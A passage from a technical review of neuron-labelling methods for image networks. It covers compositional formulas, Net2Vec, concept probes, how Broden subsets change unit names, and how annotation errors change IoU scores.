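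Formulas can also compensate for masks that are too large. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found the formula "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent" for one ResNet-18 unit and "(highway AND NOT sky) OR bridge" for another. Scene masks fill the whole picture, so removing the sky from "pasture" raises the IoU of any unit that is active mainly on the ground. "AND NOT sky" may therefore appear only because it trims the scene mask, not because the unit avoids sky.

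### Does a higher IoU mean a better description?

A search that allows formulas of up to ten concepts also considers every single label, so its best score can't be lower than the best single label's. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. With billions of candidates, some will fit a unit by chance. A researcher could check for chance fits by choosing each formula on half of the pictures and scoring it on the other half, or by running the same search on randomly rotated units.

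Mu and Andreas also inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. The meaningful units fell into three groups:

| Kind of formula | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words with related meanings | 50 | kinds of tower |
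| Unrelated words for things that look alike | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. These 28 units show how much the 31% depends on what the inspectors notice. If they had overlooked the rails, they would have classified that unit as polysemantic, and some of the 40 units they did classify that way may respond to a pattern that nobody noticed. The inspectors may also have seen patterns that aren't there, since a person who looks for a connection among ten words will often find one.

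There is some evidence that the scores reflect something about the network. Mu and Andreas found that the network tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated units with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation grew as they allowed longer formulas, but it is still weak and does not show that the well-described units caused the correct answers. In a language network they tested the same way, the correlation was −0.60.

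A single formula, like a single label, describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. La Rosa and colleagues searched for a separate formula for each range of values. They found that some activations are unspecialised, meaning they do not clearly match any concept, and that units become more specialised as their values rise. Lowering the usual threshold also favoured some types of label over others, and which types depended on whether they started from the strongest or the weakest values.

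Describing several ranges takes a lot of computation. They estimate that ordinary beam search takes at least (n − 1) × b times as long as Network Dissection, where n is the formula's maximum length and b is the number of formulas kept in each round. With up to three concepts per formula and five formulas kept, that is at least 10 times as long for one range and 50 times for five. They shortened the search by estimating each formula's IoU from the sizes and positions of its masks, and computing the exact IoU only for promising formulas.

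The method also has practical limits. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the researcher must fix the formula length in advance, and that the method needs segmentation masks and mainly suits convolutional networks. (In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), the masks come from a model instead of annotators.)

### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can discard the first part of what would have become the best formula. For one ResNet-18 unit, it returned "(balcony interior OR control tower) OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.0875, while the best three-concept formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", had an IoU of 0.1001. To find that formula, the search would have had to keep "table AND dining room" after the second round, but this pair covers only one of the things the unit responds to and can easily score lower than other pairs.

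La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, within the usual limits on how a formula may be built. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest and lowest scores that any extension could reach. If one partial formula can reach at most 0.08 and another is certain to reach 0.09, the search can discard every extension of the first without testing it.

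These limits are easiest to calculate for pixels with only one label, because the effect of each operator is known exactly. OR keeps the pixel, AND removes it, and AND NOT keeps it if the formula so far included it. For pixels with several labels, the search has only upper and lower estimates. The search took 0.08 seconds per ResNet-18 unit on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 25 labels that never overlap. It took 91 seconds on a version of ADE20K with 847 labels and no overlaps, and 96 minutes on Broden. Plain beam search took 99 minutes on Broden, and a faster version took about two minutes.

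On Broden, La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches for formulas of up to three concepts, with a beam of five:

| Network | Units with a different formula | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The averages cover only the units for which the two searches disagreed. Over a whole layer, the average gain would be less than 0.001 in each network. In DenseNet-161, 27% of the disagreements were between formulas that had the same IoU and differed only in how they joined the concepts, so beam search scored strictly lower on about 28% of the units.

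The gains are so small that a perfect search would probably have changed Mu and Andreas's average scores very little. The wording of the formulas is less reliable. For one ResNet-18 unit, the best formula was "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", which scored 0.0691, while beam search found "(butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat", which scored 0.0687. A reader would picture quite different units from these two descriptions, but a difference of 0.0004 is hardly a reason to prefer the first. Reporting only the top formula hides that others fit almost equally well. La Rosa and Gilpin mention the option of listing every formula that scores within a small margin of the best, which would be more honest, though harder to read.

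Even formulas that tie can differ in meaning. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. This can't be tested on Broden, where "ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene names and never occur in the same picture. La Rosa and Gilpin call this part of the formula "unverified". Their search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same mask in Broden but applies the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

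### Detecting one concept with several units

Finding the best description of a unit does not show how well the network detects the concept. *Net2Vec*, by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, starts from the concept and learns how to combine all the units in a layer to outline it. At each position, every unit counts as 1 if its value is in its top 0.5% and 0 otherwise. The method multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

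M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ is the activation map of unit k, Tₖ is its threshold and wₖ is its weight for the concept. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and positions above 0.5 make up the outline. Suppose that for "dog" a fur unit has a weight of 1 and a cat-ear unit has a weight of −2. A position where only the fur unit is active gets a sum of 1 and belongs to the outline. If the cat-ear unit is active there too, the sum is −1 and the position is excluded.

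Fong and Vedaldi learned such weights for the 682 Broden concepts whose pixel labels cover only part of a picture, which excludes scenes and textures. They then compared each weighted combination with the best single unit for the same concept on held-out pictures. In AlexNet, the combination did at least as well for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the fifth. In the final convolutional layers of several networks, the average IoU of combinations was two to four times that of single units if the networks had learned from human labels, and five to six times if they were self-supervised. Network Dissection may therefore have found few object detectors in self-supervised networks partly because it tested one unit at a time.

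The number of units needed varied by concept type. In AlexNet's fifth layer, outlines were best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Colours may need more units because each unit is active over only a small area, so it takes many to cover a common colour. The high number therefore does not necessarily mean that the network spreads colour over half of the layer's units. Better coverage probably also explains some of the improvement for large objects.

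The scores are also not comparable with Network Dissection's, because Fong and Vedaldi trained and scored each combination only on pictures that contain the concept. Responding to cats in pictures without dogs therefore doesn't lower the score of a combination for "dog". This may help explain why the weights for "dog" and "cat" were so similar (0.81 on a scale where 1 means the same direction).

Combinations did worse than single units mainly for concepts with few pictures, where the weights fitted the training examples too closely, and for objects that fill less than 1% of the picture. "Bottle" and "chair" also had low scores. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, attribute this to Broden's merging of pictures from different collections for these two concepts. This is plausible because annotators in different projects may have drawn outlines differently or labelled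 different kinds of chair. But other concepts, such as "cat", also have more than one source, and bottles and chairs are often small or partly hidden. Scoring each source separately would show whether merging was the cause.

The same supplement shows that a single unit's strongest responses can be misleading. The best fifth-layer unit for "train" responded more strongly to 26 pictures without trains than to any picture of a train.

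Fong and Vedaldi also found thirteen units in the fifth layer that had an IoU above 0.15 with more than one concept. One matched horses, sheep and cows at about 0.2 each, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Another matched pool tables, swimming pools and aquariums. Like the unit for vertical rails, these may each respond to one visual pattern that has no label of its own.

Counting how often a unit is the best match can overstate how much concepts share units, because even the best match may be poor. About 15% of the first-layer units were the best single unit for at least 20 concepts each. One of them was the best match for 25 concepts, but its scores included 0.25 for "aquarium", 0.0001 for "tank" and 0.0000 for "wave".

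### When an accurate direction captures the wrong thing

A set of weights is a direction in the space whose axes are the units. Researchers often learn such a direction from picture labels alone. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate pictures that contain a concept from pictures that don't. If the probe classifies new pictures accurately, they treat its direction as representing the concept.

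Net2Vec learned one set of weights for outlining each concept in a picture and another for recognising only whether the picture contained it. The concepts closest to "wheel" were "bicycle" and "motorbike" with the outlining weights, but "headlight" and "car" with the recognition weights. This is a reason for caution, because things that appear alongside a concept in pictures can help a classifier recognise it even if they are not part of it.

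In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 object concepts from Broden on a late layer of a ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. For each concept, they then trained a second probe to recognise 50 pictures without the object that the first probe had wrongly accepted. The second probes never received a picture labelled with their concept, but they still detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing.

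The two directions also had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept. Their car probe appeared to respond to roads and vegetation, and their building probe to the upper corners of the picture, where sky often appears.

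Broden's labels have gaps, so some of the wrongly accepted pictures may have contained the object. If they did, the second probe learned partly from real examples, and the 74% overstates how much a probe can achieve from context alone.

The other tests don't depend on the wrongly accepted pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used Broden's masks to cut out the objects and put them on random backgrounds. They also measured how much of the evidence for the concept came from inside its outline. They compared probes trained on picture labels with probes trained to match outlines, as in Net2Vec. An ordinary probe can give a unit a different weight at each position, so they also trained versions with one weight per unit.

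| Probe | Normal accuracy | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture labels | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Picture labels, one weight per unit | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outlines, one weight per unit | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The probes trained on picture labels were much more accurate on normal pictures than those trained on outlines, but on random backgrounds they were barely better than guessing. Anyone choosing a probe by its accuracy on normal pictures would therefore have picked the one that relied more on context. Part of the drop may have occurred because the pasted pictures look unlike anything in the network's training data. Still, the probes trained on outlines were tested on the same pictures and lost far less accuracy.

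None of the probes did well on random backgrounds, so outlines reduce the problem but don't solve it. The directions still captured something about their concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a small change along the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes.

Sparse autoencoders are another way to find directions. They are small networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's output from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They are trained without concept labels, so researchers must name the features afterwards. La Rosa and Gilpin regard them as complementary to formulas for single units, because the features summarise what a whole layer has learned but do not show which unit responds to tables. They also say there is no established way to compare the two approaches.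 If a researcher applies the autoencoder at every position of a layer, each feature produces a map that can be scored against Broden's masks in the same way as a unit's map. However, the raw number of matched concepts would favour longer lists of features, just as it favours larger layers.

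## How much do the results depend on which images and concepts are covered?

A unit can only receive a name from the dataset's list of words, and the score for that name depends only on the dataset's images. The dataset may lack a word for what the unit responds to, or it may have the word but include too few or unsuitable images of it.

Bau and colleagues warned that a unit would score poorly if it matched a concept missing from Broden, and they planned to add more kinds of concept in later versions. Such a unit could also produce other results, at least one of which is probably more misleading than a low score.

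### Missing words

Suppose a unit is active on saddles and nothing else, and the dataset has no label for saddles. If the annotators included the saddle whenever they outlined a horse, every active pixel lies inside a horse mask. If saddles make up 8% of all horse pixels, the unit's IoU with "horse" is 0.08, and the unit counts as a horse detector. If they make up 3%, the IoU is 0.03 and the unit gets no label, even though it detects saddles equally well.

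When a dataset has no label for what a unit detects, the unit can also be named after something that appears nearby. Activation maps are coarse, so a unit that responds to tennis rackets will usually also be active on part of the player's arm, and if "racket" isn't a label, "arm" may be the best match. Mu and Andreas's unit for vertical rails likewise got the names of things that have rails.

The missing name is the least harmful of these results because it is a sign that the concept list may be incomplete, whereas a unit labeled "horse" gives no sign of this.

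### Words with poor examples

A reader can tell from the concept list which concepts are missing, but not which ones have poor examples.

One problem is a lack of pixels, which can put the 0.04 cut-off out of reach. Another is a lack of pictures, which makes the measurements less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score from a sample of pictures can be from the score that an unlimited supply of similar pictures would give. Their calculation treats the unit as on or off in each picture, and the concept as present or absent. For detection accuracy, the error is then at most

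√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of pictures that contain the concept. The average scene in Broden has 38 pictures, which gives a limit of 0.22 at 95% confidence. The average object has 491, which gives 0.06. These are worst-case limits, and the typical error is smaller.

IoU is less sensitive to rare concepts because it is calculated over pictures where the unit is active and the concept is absent, as well as pictures that contain the concept. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appears in one picture in a thousand and found much larger errors in detection accuracy and AUC than in IoU.

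The problem of unsuitable pictures is harder to quantify. In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) looked through Broden's texture pictures while trying to explain how a network recognises five kinds of animal, including tigers, zebras and turtles. The "striped" pictures were patches of animals, such as tigers and fish. The "dotted" and "chequered" pictures showed clothing or materials, or came from drawing software.

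The observation comes without counts, but it matters for unit scores because a texture label covers the whole picture. A unit that responds to fur of any pattern could score well on "striped" and badly on "dotted" without detecting stripes or dots. A unit that responds to printed cloth could do the opposite.

Chiaburu and colleagues replaced Broden's pictures with computer-generated ones made from phrases such as "animal with orange fur and black stripts". Pictures generated from the bare texture words also failed to capture what distinguishes the animals, so the more specific description seems to have helped more than the change of source. Specific descriptions suit a researcher who wants to know why a network classified an image as a tiger, but one who wants to know whether a unit responds to stripes in general needs images of stripes on fur, cloth, paper and walls, all labelled with the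 same word.

### One network, two parts of Broden

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of pictures matters when the network stays the same. Their network was a ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene categories of Places365. They ran Network Dissection on its last convolutional layer twice, once with 19,733 pictures from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both sets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and parts.

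They compared the names of 123 units that passed the 0.04 cut-off with both sets. The main text says that 60 of these units got very different names, while the appendix lists 69. The difference may come from how strictly one judges the names, since the longer list includes two units called "car" with ADE20K and "bus" with Pascal. Either way, about half of the units changed their names. Here are five of them, with the score of each name on both sets:

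| Unit | Name from ADE20K | Its IoU on ADE20K | Its IoU on Pascal | Name from Pascal | Its IoU on Pascal | Its IoU on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.0 | horse | 0.171 | 0.011 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.279 | 0.0 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | 0.0 | bicycle | 0.201 | 0.018 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.086 | 0.0 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.079 | 0.064 |

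The layer has 512 units, so most failed with at least one set and are not part of the comparison. Some of these may have passed with the other set, which would also be a change of result.

Even when a unit matched the same concept in both datasets, its scores often differed. Five units were labelled "plane" with ADE20K and "airplane" with Pascal, and their scores were two to five times as high on Pascal. The unit that best matched beds scored lower on Pascal (0.075) than on ADE20K (0.151). A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore harder to reach for planes in ADE20K and for beds in Pascal.

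Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that Pascal and ADE20K contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20K ones. The gap is much smaller for chairs, which appear in 13.5% and 16.7%. The same type of scene can also look different. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room around them, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

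The choice of pictures also affected explanations of the network's answers. Each explanation came from a simple model trained to predict those answers from the labelled concepts in each picture, and it listed the concepts with the most weight. For cornfields, these were "field", "plant", "sky" and "streetlight" with ADE20K, and "tire", "sky", "dog", "water" and "signboard" with Pascal.

Combining units did not remove the problem. For each of 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the pictures, one direction in the network's activations was learned from ADE20K and another from Pascal. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two directions for the same concept were barely alike. Their average cosine similarity, where 0 means unrelated, was probably 0.087, as the paper's table reports. The text gives 0.078, but the 32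 individual values in the appendix average about 0.088. Similarity was highest for "ceiling", at 0.267, and slightly negative for "rock".

This result is striking but hard to interpret by itself, because many different directions can separate the same pictures about equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues learned pairs of directions within Broden that were much more alike, with a similarity of 0.62, but they used a different network and training method. A better comparison would be the similarity between directions learned from two halves of ADE20K.

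### Several meanings, or names tied to one set of pictures?

Unit 239 could be active on both pool tables and horses, with each set of pictures revealing only one of these concepts. Or each label could describe the unit only on the pictures that produced that label.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue against the first explanation. For each of the 69 units, they checked whether both names scored above 0.04 on the same set of pictures. Only seven units passed, including unit 383, which matched both beds and curtains on ADE20K. They conclude that the other names did not change because the units have several meanings.

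This check is weaker than it looks, because horses are probably rare in ADE20K. If they cover 0.01% of its pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, the highest possible IoU is 0.02, so no unit could pass. Unit 239's score of 0.011 for horses would then also mean that it covers about 55% of the horse pixels in ADE20K, which would make it quite a good horse detector that is also active on many other things. This coverage can't be determined from the reported score alone, because horse pixels could be more common than assumed, in which case the unit covers a smaller share of them.

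Some of the low scores may also come from differences in wording. ADE20K uses "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" for what Pascal calls "bus", "airplane" and "train", and these pairs appear to have stayed separate in the version of the labels that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. In 18 of the 69 cases, the unit's Pascal label was "bus", "airplane" or "train", and that label scored 0.0 on ADE20K every time. These zeros may mean only that ADE20K has a different word for the same object. One of these units was labelled "bridge" with ADE20K, with a score of 0.092. Its score for "autobus" must be lower, because each unit is given its highest-scoring label, but it could still be well above 0.04.

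Detection accuracy would be a better test of whether the unit has two meanings. For unit 239, this is the share of the horse area it covers in ADE20K pictures with horses, and the share of the pool-table area it covers in Pascal pictures with pool tables. This measure doesn't depend on how common horses are. If the unit covers most horses in both sets, it responds consistently to horses, and ADE20K had too few of them to show it. If it covers them only in Pascal, something else in Pascal's horse pictures may explain the match.

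A third possibility is that the unit responds to one visual pattern that neither set has a label for. Fong and Vedaldi's unit for pool tables, swimming pools and aquariums may be an example. The evidence clearly shows that the name given to a unit can depend on the pictures, but it doesn't show that units with several meanings are rare.

### Would more pictures of the same kind give the same names?

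Some units would get different names even if the researcher collected new pictures in exactly the same way. Yan and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by resampling Broden. They made 100 datasets of the same size as Broden by drawing pictures from it at random, allowing repeats. They then ran Network Dissection on each dataset and recorded how often each unit got its most frequent name.

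For a ResNet-50, the most frequent name came up in 79.2% of the runs on average. The names were much more stable than in the comparison of ADE20K with Pascal, where about half changed completely. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that chance alone does not explain why the names differ between ADE20K and Pascal.

The figure varied widely between networks. The most frequent name came up in 91.3% of the runs for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but in only 27.8% for a ConvNeXt. A typical ConvNeXt unit needed about seven names to cover 90% of the runs, compared with one or two for the transformer. This fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that few ConvNeXt units match any concept well. If a unit's best scores are all low and close together, a small change in the pictures can easily put another name first.

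Yan and colleagues use these runs to list likely names for each unit, with a guaranteed probability that the list includes the right one. The guarantee assumes that the dataset has a label for the right concept and that this concept scores clearly higher than the others. Resampling therefore can't reveal a missing label. If the dataset has no label for "saddle", a unit that detects saddles could be named "horse" in all 100 runs.

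### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the scenes they explain

A network might recognise a bathroom by first recognising the toilet and the bathtub. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether such concepts are easier to learn than the scene. For each concept with more than ten example pictures, they trained a simple classifier on the output of a ResNet-18 trained on objects.

Each classifier was measured by its average precision, which is high when the classifier scores pictures that contain the concept above those that don't. Average precision also depends on how common a concept is, so the results were adjusted as if every concept appeared in one picture in 365. The median adjusted average precision was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 scenes.

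They also took the five concepts that carried the most weight in another method's explanations of ten scenes:

| Scene | Score of the scene | Scores of the concepts that explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, door frame 2.8 |
| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

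All ten explanations included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene, and for bathrooms and kitchens, all five concepts were harder. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, although easy concepts don't guarantee that it is correct.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. The scene scores come from a network trained on the 1.6 million photographs in Places365. The concept classifiers could only adjust the weights on features that another network had already learned, and some had little more than ten examples. A low score for "screen door" may therefore mean that screen doors are hard to recognise, or that Broden has too few pictures of them. Training the scene classifiers in the same way, with equally few examples, would help to separate these explanations.

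In either case, a low score is a reason to be careful with unit names. If the available pictures of screen doors are not enough to train a classifier to recognize screen doors, they are also a poor basis for deciding that a unit detects them.

Adding more concepts to fill the gaps can also make annotators miss more of what is in each image. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk which concepts from a list appeared in a photograph, the participants found 72% of those present if the list had 8 concepts, but only 57% if it had 32. Professional annotators should do better, but they too would probably miss a larger share as the list grows.

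### Concept lists for faces and medical images

For some networks, hardly any of Broden's words are relevant. In *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2021) studied networks that judge faces, for example by age or by whether the person is smiling. They built a Face Dictionary of 50 concepts from three collections of face photographs. Of these concepts, 38 relate to a particular area of the face, such as "pointy nose", "wearing lipstick" or the movement of a muscle. The other 12 describe the apparent age, gender, ethnicity or skin tone of the whole face.

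The collections recorded whether a face had a pointy nose but did not outline the nose. The researchers used a program to locate points such as the corners of the eyes, then used those points to place an ellipse over the right area as a mask. But masks alone can't distinguish "pointy nose" from "big nose", because both cover the same area, and they can't represent age, which has no specific location.

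Teotia and colleagues therefore used IoU only to find the area of the face that a unit responds to. To choose between the concepts in that area, they compared how strongly the unit responds to faces with each one. They also compared responses for whole-face concepts, such as age. For the four age groups, they ranked all the pictures by the unit's highest activation, multiplied each picture's rank by that activation, and averaged the results within each group. They then divided each average by the sum of the four averages, so that the groups' shares add up to 1. A unit with no preference would have a share of 0.25 for each group, and they paired a unit with an age group if that group's share exceeded 0.30.

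They chose that low threshold because the shares rarely differed much. Still, the method revealed a gender bias in the training data of a network that recognises smiles. They also trained gender-recognition networks on deliberately biased data and found that many units matched the concept behind the bias. Broden has no labels for most of these concepts, so the original method could not have reported them.

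Specialised concept lists also have gaps. The Face Dictionary has four ethnicities (White, Black, Asian and Indian), so a unit that responds to any other group can only get one of these four labels or none. Teotia and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are more fluid in reality.

In medicine, the main difficulty is getting outlines. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* had only rectangles for its eight kinds of disease, though it also used a separate set of COVID-19 X-rays with outlines. Rectangles include healthy tissue, which lowers the IoU of a unit that follows the disease closely. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) found a filter that matched the whole tumour region. This is not very surprising, since the network was built to outline tumours, and it gives little information about the intermediate steps.

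*An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) notes that densely labelled medical images are generally unavailable, and relies on the pictures that activate each unit most. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) showed experts pictures of what each unit responded to in a set of mammograms and asked them to identify the patterns. Like the Mechanical Turk workers, these experts can use any words but see only the strongest responses.

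### Should the pictures resemble the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images similar to those it was trained on. For example, ADE20K's images of rooms and streets would reveal little about a network that only classifies bird species.

They also suggest a way to measure the similarity. They erased the last layer of the Places365 network and retrained it on the probing pictures to reproduce the original network's answers. If the pictures covered everything the answers depend on, the new layer should almost always agree with the old one. It agreed on 75.7% of the pictures with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. A bird network retrained on pictures from its own dataset reached 89.3%. The higher agreement with ADE20K suggests that it is closer to Places365 than Pascal is, but ADE20K also has almost twice as many pictures, which would help the new layer learn.

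But testing on a well-matched dataset can miss what a unit responds to. In the same scene network, units 183, 185 and 239 scored between 0.153 and 0.187 for horses on Pascal. With ADE20K, the better match, the same units were labelled "person", "chair" and "pool table". A researcher who followed the advice and used only ADE20K would not have learned that these units respond so clearly to horses.

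In a more worrying example from medical imaging, Yan and colleagues imagine a pneumonia-detection network with a unit that supposedly responds to cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If most of that hospital's patients have pneumonia, X-rays from the same source will show the markings and the disease together, and the unit may look like a disease detector. X-rays from a different hospital could show the disease without the markings.

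Similar pictures are therefore better for describing how a unit normally behaves, and unfamiliar ones for testing whether its name still holds when the usual surroundings change. An unexpected response to unfamiliar pictures can show that a name is too narrow, though it may not affect the network's ordinary work because, for example, horses rarely appear in kitchens. When two suitable sets are available, it makes sense to use both and report each name with its source, such as "pool table on ADE20K, horse on Pascal". By the appendix's count, 54 of the 123 units kept the same or a similar name on both sets, so a single name would be reasonably safe only for those.

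## What do missing, extra and wrong labels do to the scores?

Annotators make mistakes, so a unit can get the wrong name even if the dataset has the right word and plenty of suitable pictures. How much a mistake matters depends on whether the label is missing, extra or in the wrong place, and on whether the unit is active there.

### Half the labels missing, or twice as many

Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 500 pixels that show lamps. If the annotators labelled exactly those pixels, the unit's IoU with "lamp" is 1. If half of the labels are missing at random, the unit and the mask share 250 of the 500 pixels they cover together, so the IoU falls to 0.5. If the annotators instead labelled all 500 lamp pixels and another 500 that show no lamp, the unit and the mask share 500 of the 1,000 pixels they cover together, and the IoU is again 0.5.

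Real units are much less perfect. Consider one that is active on 200 pixels, 100 of which are among the 500 that show lamps:

| Lamp labels | Labelled pixels | Shared pixels | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Half missing at random | 250 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 500 extra, all where the unit is inactive | 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
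| Half moved to places where the unit is inactive | 500 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.077 |

Random losses leave detection accuracy alone. The unit covers 20% of the lamp pixels, so it also covers about 20% of any random half of them. Activation coverage falls because the unit's active area now seems to contain fewer lamps. If a share k of the labels survives, then

IoU = 1 / (1/(k × activation coverage) + 1/detection accuracy − 1)

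The drop from 0.167 to 0.125 leaves the unit well above the 0.04 cut-off, but it can change the unit's name. Suppose the unit also overlaps "table", with an activation coverage of 0.35 and a detection accuracy of 0.2, and the annotators labelled every table. Its IoU with "table" is then 0.146, which is lower than its IoU with "lamp" when the lamp labels are complete (0.167) but higher when half of them are missing (0.125). The missing labels therefore change the unit's name from "lamp" to "table", although the network is the same. The two concepts tie when 30% of the lamp labels are missing.

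Uneven annotation can therefore change a unit's name as well as its scores. If the annotators had also missed half of the tables, the score for "table" would have dropped to 0.103 and the unit would still have been named a lamp unit.

Even if all concepts lose the same share of their labels, the unit's name can still change. A third concept with an activation coverage and detection accuracy of 0.3 each would score 0.176 and beat "lamp". If both concepts lost half of their labels, it would score 0.111 and lose to "lamp" at 0.125. Missing labels reduce only activation coverage, so they lower the score more for a concept already limited by low activation coverage.

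The same asymmetry affects which units count as detectors. A broad unit and a narrow unit can both have an IoU of 0.07 with "dog". The broad unit covers every dog pixel, but only 7% of its active area is on dogs. The narrow unit is active only on dogs and covers 7% of their area. If half of the dog labels are missing, the broad unit drops to 0.035 and fails the cut-off, while the narrow one drops only to 0.065. If the labelled area doubles and the extra labels miss both units' active areas, the scores are reversed and the narrow unit fails instead. A layer therefore loses mainly broad detectors when labels are missing and mainly narrow ones when there are extra labels.

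### Mistakes that raise the score

Annotators are more likely to overlook a lamp if it is small, dark or half hidden, and a unit may fail to respond to the same lamps. If the 250 missing pixels in the example all lay outside the unit's active area, the shared area would still be 100 pixels. The IoU would rise from 0.167 to 0.286 because the labels would no longer include the lamps the unit misses.

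Loose outlines can also raise the score, because a unit's enlarged activation map is coarse and usually spills over the edge of an object too. Suppose the map covers a lamp of 100 pixels and a surrounding ring of 60. A precise mask of the lamp gives an IoU of 100/160, or 0.63. If a careless annotator includes 40 pixels of the ring, the IoU rises to 140/160, or 0.88.

Confusing two names changes the scores for both concepts. Suppose an annotator labels half of the lamp area "vase", and the real vases cover another 100 pixels, on which the unit is inactive. The unit's IoU with "lamp" falls to 0.125 as before. Its IoU with "vase" rises from 0 to 0.1, well above the cut-off, because the "vase" mask now has 350 pixels and shares 50 of them with the unit. If the lamp labels were any worse, or the unit responded to only some kinds of lamp, the unit could easily be classified as a vase detector.

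The mistakes people actually make when labeling can push IoU up or down, so a published IoU can't safely be treated as a lower limit. If the errors were random losses, better labels could only raise the score.

### Altering labels on purpose to test the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic to test 18 measures of how well a concept describes a unit. They wanted to know whether a measure can tell the right description from one that is too narrow or too broad, such as "black cat" or "animal" for a unit that responds to cats, rather than to study annotation errors. They imitated a description that is too narrow by removing each of the right concept's labels with a probability of one half, and one that is too broad by adding labels to randomly chosen inputs until there were about twice as many.

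A good measure should give the altered labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if this share was above 90% in all the tests.

They ran the tests on real units in eight settings. These included the output units of image classifiers, units in late hidden layers, directions trained to recognise features of birds, and the output units of two language models. They also simulated ideal units that were active exactly when the concept was present. The table gives the share of cases in which each measure noticed the change:

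| Measure | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60% | 70.4% | 69.7% |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 52.8% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
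| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |

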